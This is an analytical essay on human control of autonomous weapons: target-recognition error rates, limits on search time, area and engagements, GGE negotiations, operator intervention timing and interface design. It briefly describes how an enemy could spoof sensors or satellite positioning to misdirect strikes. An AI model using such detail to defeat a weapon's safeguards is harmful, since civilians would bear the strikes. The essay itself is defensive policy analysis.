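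The ICRC holds that planners must collect and analyse information up to the launch and, as far as feasible, during the attack, and that instructions issued in advance are not a sufficient precaution on their own. An area that was empty at dawn may fill with civilians when a market opens. A sensible plan would state when someone last observed the area, how old that observation may be at activation, and which findings would require calling off the launch. If planners find civilians after launch, the commander can cancel or suspend the attack only if someone can still communicate with the weapon.

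The main objection is that this condition is stricter than IHL, which permits some expected civilian harm if it is not excessive. Much fighting takes place in towns, and a force that accepted the condition could hardly use autonomous weapons there. The ICRC reasons that users are least able to foresee harm in towns, because civilians and soldiers are close together, circumstances change quickly, and damage to one building or power line can have effects far away. A less strict rule might allow the weapons to be used in a large area with a few civilians, but it would depend on an estimate of how often the weapon will be wrong, which is easy to misjudge.

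### An invented example: one recogniser in different places

The following figures are invented. Suppose that a weapon's recogniser flags as military 95% of the military vehicles it examines and 1% of the civilian ones. It examines each vehicle once, and the weapon selects every flagged vehicle.

A road near a base has 20 military and 20 civilian vehicles. On average, the weapon selects 19 of the military vehicles and 0.2 of the civilian ones, so about 1% of its selections (0.2 of 19.2) are wrong. A town also has 20 military vehicles, but it has 2,000 civilian ones. There the weapon selects an average of 19 military vehicles and 20 civilian ones, so about 51% of its selections (20 of 39) are wrong.

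The recogniser performs equally well in both places. It makes more mistakes in the town because it has a hundred times as many chances to make them. In general, the share of wrong selections is

*fC* / (*fC* + *dM*),

where *C* and *M* are the numbers of civilian and military vehicles, *f* is the rate of false flags and *d* the rate of detection. Engineers can improve *f* and *d*, whereas the choice of situation determines *C* and *M*.

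| Vehicles present | Detection rate | False-flag rate | Correct selections | Wrong selections | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 military, 20 civilian | 95% | 1% | 19 | 0.2 | 1% |
| 20 military, 2,000 civilian | 95% | 1% | 19 | 20 | 51% |
| 20 military, 2,000 civilian | 100% | 1% | 20 | 20 | 50% |
| 20 military, 2,000 civilian | 95% | 0.5% | 19 | 10 | 34% |
| 20 military, 20 civilian, all the same model of lorry | 95% | 95% | 19 | 19 | 50% |

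Perfect detection would hardly help in the town, and halving the rate of false flags would still leave a third of the selections wrong. For the share of wrong selections to be as low as on the road near the base, the recogniser would have to flag only 0.01% of civilian vehicles, a hundredfold improvement. Moving the attack to that road would achieve the same share with the existing weapon. The situation can therefore matter more than the recogniser's accuracy, and a commander cannot judge from a manufacturer's accuracy figure alone whether a particular attack would be acceptable.

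The last row of the table concerns the choice of target. If soldiers and civilians drive the same model of lorry, the recogniser flags both equally often, and half its selections are wrong even on the road near the base. No improvement in recognition would change that, but restricting the weapon to tanks would lower the rate of false flags because few civilian vehicles resemble a tank.

### How these limits fail, and the signs of failure

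Old intelligence can undermine both limits at once. If the 20 military vehicles leave the road near the base before the weapon arrives, it will select a civilian vehicle in about one attack out of five, and every selection it makes will be wrong. Before launch, the warning sign is a long gap since anyone last observed the area. During the attack, far fewer detections than the planners expected suggest that the enemy has gone, and far more suggest that something else matches the profile.

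An enemy can also exploit the profile. The ICRC lists hacking, spoofing and other forms of deception among the reasons these weapons are less reliable in war than in peacetime. A dummy tank with a heater inside may only waste a munition, but a transmitter that imitates a military radar from the roof of a civilian building could draw a strike onto the people below. Planners might suspect deception if a target appears where it makes no military sense, or if several targets give identical readings. They need to know how the sensor works to recognise such signs, much as the user of a laser-guided bomb must know how smoke affects the laser.

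Civilian objects may have military signatures without anyone intending to deceive. Farmers may drive former army lorries, and a relief agency may use the same trucks as the local garrison. Planners can look for such objects before launch by running the target profile on recent images of the area and having people check each match. If the matches include the farmers' lorries, the planners need a narrower profile or a different area.

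The same check can reveal that the weapon's test data did not match the conditions where it will be used. A recogniser that wrongly flagged 1% of civilian vehicles in a desert trial may flag far more in a snowy town with different makes of car, at night or in fog. If software learned the profile from pictures in which most military vehicles stood on mud, it may respond partly to the mud. The December draft of the GGE on LAWS called for testing that includes realistic simulations of use in operational environments. Stop Killer Robots cautioned that simulations can indicate how simpler, deterministic weapons will behave but cannot reliably test more complex ones. Images from the actual area are better evidence, though they show only how it looked when they were taken. Planners who have neither such images nor trials in similar conditions do not know the false-flag rate for that place, and should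 not assume that the advertised rate applies.

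## Planning control: limiting duration, area and number of attacks

An autonomous weapon attacks some time after people have assessed the situation. Suppose a reconnaissance drone photographs ten square kilometres of open country at noon, and analysts find enemy vehicles there but no civilians. A minute later, that is almost certainly still true. By evening, farmers may have driven home through the area, and the enemy may have left. The analysts' assessment was correct at noon but no longer describes the area.

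A larger area makes the analysts' assessment less reliable, much as a longer wait does. Analysts can examine every vehicle and building at a single road junction, but across a hundred square kilometres more farmyards go without close inspection, so the assessment is weaker from the start. It also goes out of date sooner, because people can enter the area by more roads.

These limits matter legally because the duty to take constant care to spare civilians requires reassessment as circumstances change. Norway made this point to the GGE, according to the United Nations transcript, and said that a judgement made before activation is sometimes enough, but not always. Limits on duration and area make that judgement more likely to be enough because they leave less time and space for circumstances to change. A limit on the number of engagements restricts the damage the weapon can do once the judgement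 is wrong, although it doesn't keep the judgement current.

Jonathan Kwik calls restricting the circumstances in which a weapon operates "context control". It is one of the five elements in *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, which he drew from official statements, policy papers and academic work published between 2013 and 2021. In his account, operators choose the restrictions based on what they know about the weapon and the target area, and this knowledge and the restrictions together let them predict what the weapon will do.

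### An illustrative model

The figures in this model are invented. Suppose that an area contains no civilian vehicles when the weapon starts searching and that they then arrive at a steady rate. The weapon examines each one once and attacks every one that it wrongly flags as military. Then

expected wrongful engagements = area × civilian arrivals per unit area and hour × hours × false-alarm rate.

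With 0.3 arrivals per square kilometre and hour and a false-alarm rate of 1%, the same rate of false flags as on the road near the base, the results are:

| Area and duration | Civilian arrivals | Expected wrongful engagements | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 km² for half an hour | 1.5 | 0.015 | 1.5% |
| 100 km² for half an hour | 15 | 0.15 | 14% |
| 10 km² for six hours | 18 | 0.18 | 16% |
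| 100 km² for six hours | 180 | 1.8 | 83% |

The last mission covers ten times the area of the first for twelve times as long, so the expected number of wrongful engagements is 120 times as high. The last column is 1 − *e*^(−*N*), where *N* is the expected number. This formula holds only if arrivals and errors are independent of one another.

The same arrival rate shows how fast an assessment goes out of date. In 10 km², three civilian vehicles arrive per hour on average, so after about 14 minutes there is an even chance that the finding "no civilians here" has become false. In 100 km², the chance is even after less than a minute and a half.

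Errors are often not independent. Civilians flee in convoys, so vehicles of the same kind arrive together, and fog or dust can affect every reading in an afternoon. The recogniser may also have a weakness that matters only in some places. Suppose it flags 10% of civilian vehicles in one place out of ten, where the local vans resemble army ones, and none anywhere else. Its average false-alarm rate is still 1%, and a mission over 100 km² for six hours still has an expected 1.8 wrongful engagements. But the chance of at least one falls from 83% to about 10%, and when a mission goes wrong, the weapon attacks around 18 civilian vehicles. A force could fly several missions without incident and wrongly conclude that its limits were tight enough.

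The model also includes only one examination of each vehicle, so it underestimates the risk when the weapon examines a vehicle repeatedly. If a van stays in the area and the weapon examines it twenty times, with an independent 1% chance of flagging it each time, the chance that the weapon flags it at least once is about 18%. Long missions therefore add risk even where few new civilians arrive.

### Setting the time limit

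Planners should count time from the last observation of the area, because the assessment starts to go out of date then. Suppose the latest images are 40 minutes old at launch, the flight takes 20 minutes and the weapon may search for 30. The time limit in the order is 30 minutes, but the assessment is 90 minutes old by the end of the search. In the model's smaller area, an average of three civilian vehicles would have arrived before the search began. If they stayed, the expected number of wrongful engagements would be 0.045, three times the figure in the table.

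The next step is to look for foreseeable changes, such as a shift change at a factory or the end of the school day. A time limit that expires before such an event is much better than one of the same length that includes it. Moving the attack can also be better than shortening it. The United States told the GGE that the appropriate measure is sometimes to change the time or location of an attack, and asked for the measure on limits to include the word "adjust". If only a tenth as many civilians use the roads at three in the morning, moving the attack to that hour reduces the expected errors as much as cutting the search area to a tenth would, and the weapon can still search the whole area.

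Short time limits have a military disadvantage. A radar-hunting munition with a half-hour limit may find no radars switched on in that time, and an enemy who learns the limit can wait for it to pass. Commanders will therefore want longer limits against targets that hide. If someone can observe the area again, it makes more sense to do that and launch a second weapon than to let the first keep searching on old information.

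Planners must also decide what the weapon does when its permitted time ends. Under the December 2025 draft of the GGE on LAWS, states should ensure that people can deactivate the weapon in a timely manner "and/or" that it can destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself. With that wording, an automatic mechanism could replace an operator's stop command. A munition that destroys itself may drop fragments on whatever is below, while one that deactivates itself may leave explosives on the ground. A drone can avoid both problems by flying home if it has enough fuel left.

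### Drawing the boundary

The same draft called for limiting an autonomous weapon to "a defined perimeter" without giving a size. A mission may need several boundaries, because the area where a weapon is allowed to fly can safely be larger than the area where it is allowed to attack. The attack boundary should be based on what people have checked rather than on the weapon's range.

The boundary of the weapon's permitted area also has to allow for error. If the weapon's estimate of its position may be wrong by 200 metres and its warhead can injure people 100 metres away, planners should draw the boundary at least 300 metres inside the area they have checked. If the checked area is a square of 10 km², this margin removes about a third of it. If that is too much, planners have to check a wider area or use a weapon that navigates more accurately.

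Drawing boundaries too wide is probably the most common failure. A headquarters may draw one rectangle for a whole sector because this is quicker than drawing twenty shapes, and the rectangle may include a village. Suppose civilian vehicles arrive at a rate of 10 per square kilometre per hour in the village and 0.1 in the surrounding countryside. If the village covers 2 km² of a 100 km² rectangle, the average is still about 0.3, as in the model, but two thirds of all arrivals are in the village, which a planner who has only the average cannot see. Excluding the village removes 2% of the search area and reduces the expected number of wrongful engagements over six hours from 1.8 to about 0.6.

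Navigation errors can take a weapon outside its permitted area even when the boundary is well drawn. The weapon enforces the boundary by comparing its estimated position with stored coordinates. If an enemy transmits false satellite signals that shift the estimate by two kilometres, the area where the weapon can attack also shifts by two kilometres, and its log will record that it stayed inside the boundary. A second way of finding its position, such as matching the terrain below against a map, can reveal the discrepancy. Designers then have to make the weapon stop attacking when the two estimates disagree, because the second method gives little protection if the weapon simply relies on one of them.

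### Capping engagements and requiring fresh authorisation

If a weapon may carry out only three engagements, it can wrongly attack at most three targets, however badly the planners misjudged the traffic or the recogniser. This limit holds whether or not the weapon's errors are independent, but its average benefit depends on how the errors are distributed. Suppose no enemy vehicles use up the allowance in the earlier example of a six-hour mission over 100 km². If errors are independent, a cap of three lowers the expected number of wrongful engagements only from 1.8 to about 1.6. If they all come from the one place in ten with the confusing vans, the cap lowers it from 1.8 to 0.3. A cap therefore helps most against errors that repeat, which planners are also least likely to have foreseen.

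A reasonable starting point for a cap on the number of attacks is the number of targets that people have confirmed. If reconnaissance has found four rocket launchers, a cap of four lets the weapon attack all of them, and an attempt at a fifth attack would suggest that the weapon has found something else. A cap works less well for defence, because a ship's gun limited to three attacks would not fire at a fourth missile. The crew of a Phalanx would reasonably refuse such a limit and rely instead on the fact that few kinds of object approach a ship at a missile's speed.

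Caps also have to cover the whole operation. The single-use Harpy has a built-in cap of one, but a force that launches fifty of them has authorised fifty engagements. Weapons that cannot communicate with one another cannot keep a common count, so planners have to divide the total among them before launch. Even a strict cap limits only the number of engagements, and one against a full bus may kill more people than three against private cars.

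Once the weapon has made the permitted number of attacks, someone has to decide whether it may continue. Norway described a cap followed by "some kind of reauthorization" as a very practical way to keep results in line with what commanders intended before activation. The authorising officer would need to know what the earlier attacks hit, whether anyone has observed the area since, and how much of the original time limit remains. A surprising result, such as two attacks in a part of the area where analysts had seen no vehicles, is a good reason to stop even if the weapon has not reached its cap.

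An officer who renews the permission using the same noon photographs starts a new time limit without updating the assessment. Over the model's smaller area, twelve half-hour missions produce a total of 0.18 expected wrongful engagements, the same as one six-hour mission. Dividing the time into shorter periods reduces the risk only if people learn something between periods and act on it.

### The dispute over naming the number of engagements

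In 2023, the GGE concluded that states should limit the types of targets and the duration and scope of operations, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report* (2023). The December 2025 draft added "the number of engagements that LAWS can undertake autonomously" to what counts as the scale of an operation. The phrase was still in the draft that delegations brought to the September 2026 session, where Human Rights Watch listed it among the elements states should keep. The chair then left it out of his suggested compromise wording.

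Denmark welcomed the deletion but gave no reason in its statement. Judging by the replies of those who wanted the phrase back, the main argument for deleting it was that it was redundant. Norway accepted that "scale of operation" already covers the number of engagements, while the ICRC denied that naming the number would be merely "duplicative or redundant". Both said the phrase gave concrete guidance on what limiting the scale means. Nigeria called it an important operational safeguard and warned that removing it would weaken a carefully balanced package. According to the ICRC, Portugal, Ireland and Egypt also asked for the phrase to be restored.

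The argument from redundancy is correct about the wording, but the limits work differently. Restrictions on time and area make errors less frequent, while a cap on the number of attacks limits how many can occur even if errors are far more frequent than expected. A commander who sees only "scale, duration and geographical scope" could reasonably take scale to mean the number of weapons and never consider how many times each may attack. The military disadvantage of caps is a better objection, but it applies to low caps, and the phrase did not specify a number.

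Supporters of mentioning the number of engagements appear to have lost. According to the United Nations transcript, the chair said when presenting a revised draft on 3 September that one measure was now essentially in line with the language of the 2023 report. Its place in his list suggests that this was the measure on limits, and the 2023 conclusion does not mention the number of engagements. The Group adopted its final report the next day, so the phrase probably stayed out. A state can still cap the number of engagements as part of limiting the scale of an operation, but the adopted wording would not mention that option.

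### Why the texts set no numbers, and why the rules on mines do

Nobody has put a figure on these limits, including the ICRC, which wants them to be mandatory but expects their details to vary from case to case. Roff and Moyes had also left open how far a human can be from an act, in distance or time, and still control it.

The model shows why a single limit would not suit every mission. Suppose a stretch of open sea has 0.001 civilian arrivals per square kilometre per hour. A weapon with the same false-alarm rate could then search 100 km² for six hours with 0.006 expected wrongful engagements, fewer than in half an hour over 10 km² of the countryside in the table. A universal half-hour limit would forbid the mission at sea, even though it is safer than the countryside mission that the limit would allow.

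There are also political reasons for the lack of numerical limits. According to a United Nations transcript, Russia told states preparing for the CCW's review conference that the specific forms and methods of human control should be left to states. The United States argued that IHL does not impose time limits on weapons in the abstract. Since the CCW works by consensus, either country could block a figure. Cyprus Mail's *Countries agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (2026) reported in November that states will continue discussing new rules for another two years. They have not settled whether those rules will be binding. Without a figure, a state that lets a weapon search for a month still meets a requirement to limit its duration.

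The CCW has nevertheless set numbers for some mines. Its Amended Protocol II, which contains the restrictions of 1996, covers mines that forces deliver from a distance, for instance by artillery or aircraft. Under Article 6 and the Technical Annex, anti-personnel mines of this kind must meet two standards:

- No more than 10% of activated mines may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days.
- Each mine must have a back-up that deactivates it, typically by running down a battery, so that no more than one in a thousand still works as a mine after 120 days.

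If a force scatters 10,000 such mines, the annex therefore allows up to 1,000 to fail to destroy themselves within a month, but no more than 10 to still function after four months. The annex also requires forces to record the coordinates of the area's reference points, the number and types of mines, when they were laid and their self-destruction periods. These records cover much the same things as planning limits on an autonomous weapon. As a concession, states could postpone compliance for older mines by up to nine years after the protocol entered into force.

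States could agree on these figures partly because they describe the device. A manufacturer can test how many timers fail, and the result does not depend much on whether the mine lies near a village. The figures don't show that a place will remain free of civilians for 30 days, or that 30 days is a suitable search time for a drone. But a rule for autonomous weapons could take the same form. States might require, for example, that no more than one weapon in a thousand can still attack after its time limit expires, while commanders set the limit for each mission. The GGE's final report offers little basis for such a standard because, as Human Rights Watch noted, it dropped the earlier references to predictability and reliability.

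The United States also cited Amended Protocol II as a model, but chose the paragraph on remotely delivered mines other than anti-personnel ones, such as anti-vehicle mines. That paragraph gives no figures and requires self-destruction or self-neutralisation only "to the extent feasible", with a back-up designed to stop the mine from working once it no longer serves its military purpose. Under the American proposal, states would neutralise or deactivate an autonomous weapon, where feasible, when it no longer serves the purpose for which it was activated. This is flexible, but it ties the end of the operation to what the attacker still wants to achieve. A weapon hunting radars serves its purpose for as long as the enemy has radars, so it may still be active weeks after the last reliable observation of the area.

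### Limits that the weapon can change

These limits work only if the weapon cannot change them itself. Its software might extend the search area after finding no targets, or machine learning during the mission might change which objects match the target profile. Under the December draft, states should ensure that a weapon cannot significantly modify its mission parameters without human intervention, "including through real-time machine learning".

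In September, delegations disagreed about draft wording that allowed substantial changes only if a human carried out or authorised them. Israel objected that lawful updates may occur within predefined constraints without anyone's involvement at the time, and wanted to rule out only changes that would violate IHL. But if no human is involved while the weapon is operating, the weapon itself would have to determine whether a change would violate IHL. Belgium found the draft too loose because "a human" could be an employee of the manufacturer who approves a change that the weapon has proposed. It wanted the text to specify a human operating the system.

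The chair kept the provision but replaced "substantially" with "material", which he considered less ambiguous. The new wording still allows gradual change. If a weapon enlarged its search area by 5% at a time, each step might seem immaterial, but twenty steps would make the area more than two and a half times as large. It makes sense to compare each new area with the limits that people originally approved.

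Türkiye joined the consensus on the basis of its own interpretation of the provision, which had become paragraph 36(d). According to the United Nations transcript, it understood the paragraph to allow autonomous functions, including self-protection and navigation, within mission parameters that a human had authorised beforehand. This seems unproblematic for navigation, because a weapon that chooses its own route around a storm has not changed where it may attack. Self-protection is harder to assess, because it could mean dodging a missile or firing at whatever launched it. For the weapon to fire back, the planners would have had to include those launchers among the permitted targets and count the shot towards the cap on attacks.

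Israel's concern about routine updates is compatible with the wish for fixed limits if designers keep the limits separate from the targeting software. The targeting software can choose routes and search patterns, while a separate component holds the boundary, the timer and the count of engagements, which the targeting software can read but not alter. Testers can check the separation by placing targets the weapon would otherwise attack just outside the boundary, or revealing them just after the time limit, and seeing whether the weapon attacks them.

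## Action control: supervising, intervening and deactivating

Even if a commander sets every limit carefully, a bus may pull up beside the target while the weapon is on its way. If the bus makes the attack unlawful, IHL requires people to do everything feasible to call off the attack. The ICRC infers from this duty that users must be able to monitor an autonomous weapon, assess the circumstances, and intervene and deactivate it in time. The ICRC says that almost all autonomous weapons already have an operator who supervises them in real time and can intervene. How much this supervision protects people depends largely on how long an intervention takes.

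### From the weapon's report to a stopped attack

An intervention begins when the weapon reports that it is attacking something. The operator has to notice the report, understand what the weapon is about to hit and what is near it, and decide whether to stop it. The command then travels to the weapon, and the weapon breaks off. The operator has control only if

reporting + noticing + understanding + deciding + transmission + stopping < time until the effect becomes irreversible.

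In a hypothetical example, a drone's attack on a vehicle becomes irreversible 20 seconds after it begins. One operator supervises two such drones, which begin their attacks at the same moment, and deals with the attacks one at a time.

| Step | Duration | First attack: completed after | Second attack: completed after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting | 1 s | 1 s | 1 s |
| Noticing | 3 s | 4 s | 19 s |
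| Understanding | 8 s | 12 s | 27 s |
| Deciding | 4 s | 16 s | 31 s |
| Transmission | 1 s | 17 s | 32 s |
| Stopping | 1 s | 18 s | 33 s |

The operator stops the first attack with 2 seconds to spare. Both reports arrive after 1 second, but the operator turns to the second attack only after 16 seconds and stops it 13 seconds too late. To stop both in time, the operator would have to notice, understand and decide in 8.5 seconds per attack instead of 15.

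A margin of 2 seconds is also small for a single attack. If 18 seconds is only the average, and intervention times are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 3 seconds, about a quarter of interventions would take longer than the 20 seconds available. For 99% of them to succeed, the operator would need about 25 seconds.

A faster radio link hardly helps, because the operator's steps take 15 of the 18 seconds. Designers can gain more time by having the drone alert the operator when it starts tracking a vehicle instead of when it starts the attack, or by building in a delay before it strikes, though both also give the target more time to escape. The ICRC argues that if a weapon is too fast for anyone to intervene, the rules on precautions may require the attacker to choose a different one, including a non-autonomous weapon, where that is feasible and would reduce civilian harm. Whether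 fast defensive systems should be an exception depends on how much planning control can achieve alone.

Some definitions of supervised weapons omit the time condition. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) cites one that refers to force under the oversight of an operator who can override the robot's actions. A weapon could meet that definition even if the operator's override always came too late. *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the U.S. Department of Defense directive on such weapons, is stricter. It defines an operator-supervised weapon as one designed so that operators can intervene and terminate engagements "before unacceptable levels of damage occur".

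### Why a stop command can come too late

The effect of an attack may become irreversible well before anything explodes. An unguided bomb dropped from 500 metres takes about ten seconds to fall, so to hit the vehicle 20 seconds after the attack begins, the drone has to release it at about 10 seconds. If the operator's command to stop takes effect at 18 seconds, the bomb will still land. Similarly, a gun can stop firing on command, but the rounds already in the air can't be stopped.

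Guided munitions may allow more time to intervene. If a missile has a data link, an operator may be able to steer it away or destroy it in flight, and a loitering munition can break off its dive until it is too low to pull up. But the missile or its fragments will still land somewhere. Over open country, the operator may have several harmless places to send it, while in a town there may be none by the time anyone notices the mistake.

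Planners therefore have to work out the last moment when a command to intervene is still useful for each combination of weapon, munition and range. A countdown to impact on the operator's screen would mislead the operator into thinking they could still act after that moment had passed.

### Approving, vetoing and aborting

Armed forces can give the operator one of three tasks: approving each attack before it can start, deciding within a fixed time whether to veto it, or supervising the weapon with the power to abort an attack under way. Strictly speaking, each approval is a new activation and so belongs to planning control, but a force deciding what its operators will do has to compare all three.

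| | Approval | Veto | Supervision with power to abort |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the operator does nothing | No attack | The attack starts when the time runs out | The attack continues |
| What limits the operator's time | The target may escape | The length of the veto window | The time until the effect becomes irreversible |
| Two simultaneous attacks, with the delays above | The second drone waits 32 seconds for an answer | The second attack starts unless the window is longer than 32 seconds | The second attack stops 13 seconds too late |

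The main advantage of approval is that a slow, distracted or absent operator causes a missed target instead of a wrongful attack. But the operator's information may be out of date by the time the weapon strikes, so approval doesn't remove the need for a way to abort. Approval may also become a reflex. Firlej and Taeihagh (2020), in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, quote an American delegation to the GGE, which argued that an operator who reflexively presses a button to approve recommended strikes exercises "little, if any, judgment over the use of force".

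American policy doesn't require this kind of approval. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, calls the requirement for a human in the loop a myth. Where forces do keep approval, it may depend on little more than a rule. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, some weapons can now operate fully autonomously but are kept semi-autonomous "by doctrine and policy alone". A commander under pressure could presumably drop such a rule without changing the weapon.

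With a veto, silence counts as consent. A silent operator may have examined the target and found nothing wrong, or may be busy with another attack, away from the screen or cut off by jamming, and the weapon cannot distinguish these cases. A veto also gives little control if the window is too short. In the example, an operator needs 17 seconds to get a veto to the drone, so they could meet a ten-second window only by skipping most of the thinking.

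An operator who supervises an attack with the power to abort it has no fixed period in which to decide. The time available depends on the range and speed of each attack, and it may already be running out when the operator first looks at the screen. This design makes most sense where delay is dangerous. A Phalanx crew who had to approve every shot might be killed before approving the first. A drone hunting parked lorries can usually wait for approval, so requiring it seems the better choice for such attacks, provided that the operator has the time and information to refuse.

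### Sharkey's five levels of control

Noel Sharkey, the chair of ICRAC, ranked the possible arrangements in the guidelines he wrote for the group in 2018. He adapted the ranking from research on how people supervise machines:

1. A human deliberates about a target before starting any attack.
2. A program lists targets, and a human chooses among them.
3. A program picks the target, but needs a human's approval to attack it.
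4. A program picks the target, and a human has a limited time to veto the attack.
5. A program picks the target and attacks it with no human involved.

Sharkey considers level 1 ideal. Level 2 could be acceptable if the human deliberates about each target, although people may be tempted to pick whichever target is at the top of a ranked list. He rejects the other three levels.

He objects to level 3 (approval) because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. He relies on an experiment with an interface for supervising Tomahawk missiles, in which operators became less accurate when the computer's recommendation was wrong.

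The veto at level 4 has the same problem and adds time pressure. Sharkey draws on the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast, automatic thinking and slow deliberation. When people think automatically, they settle on one answer and suppress doubt, invent causes and intentions, tend to believe the information they are given, and ignore missing evidence. An operator who sees a man firing a rifle may take him for a fighter, when a quick look around would show that he is shooting at a wolf that is after his goats. An operator with only a few seconds to veto won't look around. Sharkey also objects that a veto undermines IHL's presumptions in favour of civilians, because the attack goes ahead unless somebody stops it.

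He rejects level 5 because the weapon both selects the target and applies the force, so no human decides on the particular attack. His conditions for meaningful control include that a human is fully aware of the target area when a specific attack begins, thinks actively about the attack, has enough time to deliberate, and can abort the attack quickly. A level 5 weapon could have an abort button and still fail most of these conditions.

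The scale has no separate level for a weapon that attacks by itself while an operator watches and can abort the attack. Such a weapon resembles level 4 because a human can object, and level 5 because it attacks without waiting for one. Either way, Sharkey's standard would exclude it. The standard would therefore also exclude the supervised defensive weapons that the ICRC cites as evidence that armed forces already limit autonomy in practice.

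The levels also describe who proposes a target and who decides, but not how long the decision takes. An operator who has ten minutes and a second source of information to approve a single target may deliberate better than one who has ten seconds to choose from a list. Sharkey allows for the effect of time and information at level 2 but not at level 3. His outright rejection of approval therefore needs evidence that extra time and information do not eliminate automation bias, which a single experiment cannot establish.

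Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019) apply a slightly modified version of the scale more flexibly. They propose "if-then" rules that would set the legally required level of control for each use based on the weapon's mission, where it will operate and how it performs its tasks. Under such rules, a weapon that shoots down missiles over open sea might need less human involvement than one that attacks vehicles near a village. The difficulty then lies in writing the conditions, since a state could describe almost any mission as one that needs little control.

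### What the interface must show

Operators far from the weapon know only what the interface shows them about an attack. Puscas (2022), in *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, writes that an interface must let operators observe the weapon's status, predict its behaviour and direct it. All three are necessary for an intervention. For example, an operator who sees that a drone has turned towards a building, but doesn't know whether it is attacking or avoiding bad weather, may stop it too late or for no reason.

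They also need what human-factors researchers call situation awareness, which has three stages. In the example of the bus, the operator first has to see it, then understand that people are getting off beside the target, and then foresee that they will still be there when the weapon strikes. A close-up of the target may show none of this. For an attack on a vehicle, a useful display would include:

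- the object under attack and the features that matched it to the target profile;
- the whole area that the warhead could endanger;
- the time left in which a stop command would still work;
- the age of the picture and the state of the radio link;
- the weapon's current mode and what it will do if the operator does nothing.

An operator can easily overlook how old an image is. If the link fails and the last image stays on the screen, a street that was empty will still look empty after people have entered it.

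The American directive requires interfaces to be "readily understandable" to trained operators, to distinguish clearly between the operator's actions and the system's, and to give transparent feedback on the system's status. Puscas warns against reading "readily understandable" as a call for simplicity, because a simple display may merely hide the system's complexity. Too much information is also dangerous, and she attributes the USS Vincennes's misidentification of an Iranian airliner in 1988 partly to an overly complex display.

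Explanations of the software's reasoning involve the same trade-off. A panel that shows why the recogniser flagged a van as military could help an operator spot a mistake, but reading it takes time. If it adds 5 seconds to the example, the intervention takes 23 seconds and fails. Such explanations are more useful in training, where operators can learn what the recogniser tends to get wrong, than during a fast attack.

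An interface can also make better use of the operator's attention. Puscas describes studies in which operators of reconnaissance drones wanted to "fly the camera" because they cared about where it pointed, not about the aircraft's roll, pitch and yaw. Designers responded with controls that spared operators from steering the aircraft directly. Similar controls could help the supervisor of an armed drone, for whom freedom to look around the target may matter more than control of the flight path.

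No display can keep an operator alert through hours in which nothing happens. The British defence ministry has suggested giving operators things to search for, such as defined objects or anomalies, and some designers favour prompts to check the system's status. One expert Puscas interviewed thought operators need meaningful tasks instead. The example allows three seconds for noticing, which assumes that the operator is already paying attention, and the evidence on human supervisors gives reason to doubt this.

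### How many weapons one person can supervise

Each drone usually has at least one operator of its own. *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating mission-critical operations, reports that this was the baseline for American military drones when DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began to test alternatives. US civil rules also forbid one person from flying more than one small drone at a time without a waiver.

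*Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (2023) describes DARPA field exercises at US Army urban training sites in which one "swarm commander" directed a mixed group of air and ground robots while researchers measured the commander's workload. According to IEEE Spectrum, commanders in one particularly hard multi-day exercise were overloaded only 3% of the time.

This result is impressive, but the task differed from stopping a wrongful attack. The commanders selected a "play" for the swarm and made minor adjustments, much like a quarterback, rather than steering individual vehicles, as the lead researcher explains in Oregon State University's *One person can supervise swarm 100 robots study finds*. Someone can manage a mission this way without examining what a particular robot is about to do. Overload during 3% of an eight-hour shift also adds up to about 14 minutes.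 It is most likely when a lot is happening at once, which is also when several weapons may be attacking.

Fan-out is an estimate of how many drones one person can control. *FleetScape* (2026), a paper on a mixed-reality table for supervising drone fleets, explains that it depends on activity time, roughly how long a drone can work between interventions, and interaction time, how long each intervention occupies the operator. In its simplest form, fan-out is activity time divided by interaction time. If each armed drone begins an attack every five minutes on average and the operator needs 15 seconds to assess each attack, fan-out is 300 / 15 = 20 drones. The operator must assess correct attacks too, because nobody knows which attacks are wrong before looking.

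Twenty drones would be far too many for one operator. Fan-out is an average, but control over an attack depends on whether the operator is free at that moment. With twenty drones the operator would be busy every second, and attacks do not arrive at regular intervals. If the operator has 20 seconds to stop each attack, they can stop two successive attacks only if these begin at least 13 seconds apart. If the drones attack independently and at random, 58% of attacks by a group of twenty would begin less than 13 seconds after the previous one. With five drones, about 20% still would.

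A force that wants one person to supervise several drones can have the drones take turns, so that none begins an attack until the operator has dealt with the previous attack. This preserves control but slows the attacks, and it works only while the drones or a central controller can coordinate them. The force can also divide the drones among more operators, but it then loses some of the personnel savings that made the drones attractive.

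### Deactivating the weapon

After an operator aborts an attack, the weapon can still begin another. Aborting may be enough if the problem is limited to a single bus. But if the weapon has mistaken a civilian van for an army one, it may repeat the mistake elsewhere, so the operator should suspend all attacks or deactivate the weapon.

A command that stops every weapon in a group also partly solves the problem of simultaneous attacks. In the example, an operator who becomes suspicious about the first attack could halt both drones after 18 seconds without having looked at the second attack. However, the operator may abandon a lawful attack by doing so. Operators will use such a command promptly only if their superiors accept that some stops will prove unnecessary.

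The American directive calls for "clear procedures" to activate and deactivate a system's functions. The weapon should also confirm that it has carried out the command, because an operator who receives no confirmation can't tell whether the weapon is off or has merely stopped transmitting. The link also needs protection against false commands, which an enemy could use to stop the weapon or to restart it after the operator has deactivated it.

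Deactivating a weapon can itself be dangerous. Switching off a ship's gun, for instance, leaves the crew exposed to the next missile. An operator may reasonably hesitate to switch it off, so crews need to decide beforehand what would justify doing so.

### What the weapon should do when communications fail

An operator cannot stop a weapon that is out of contact, so designers and planners must decide in advance whether it will continue, return, hold fire or neutralise itself if contact is lost.

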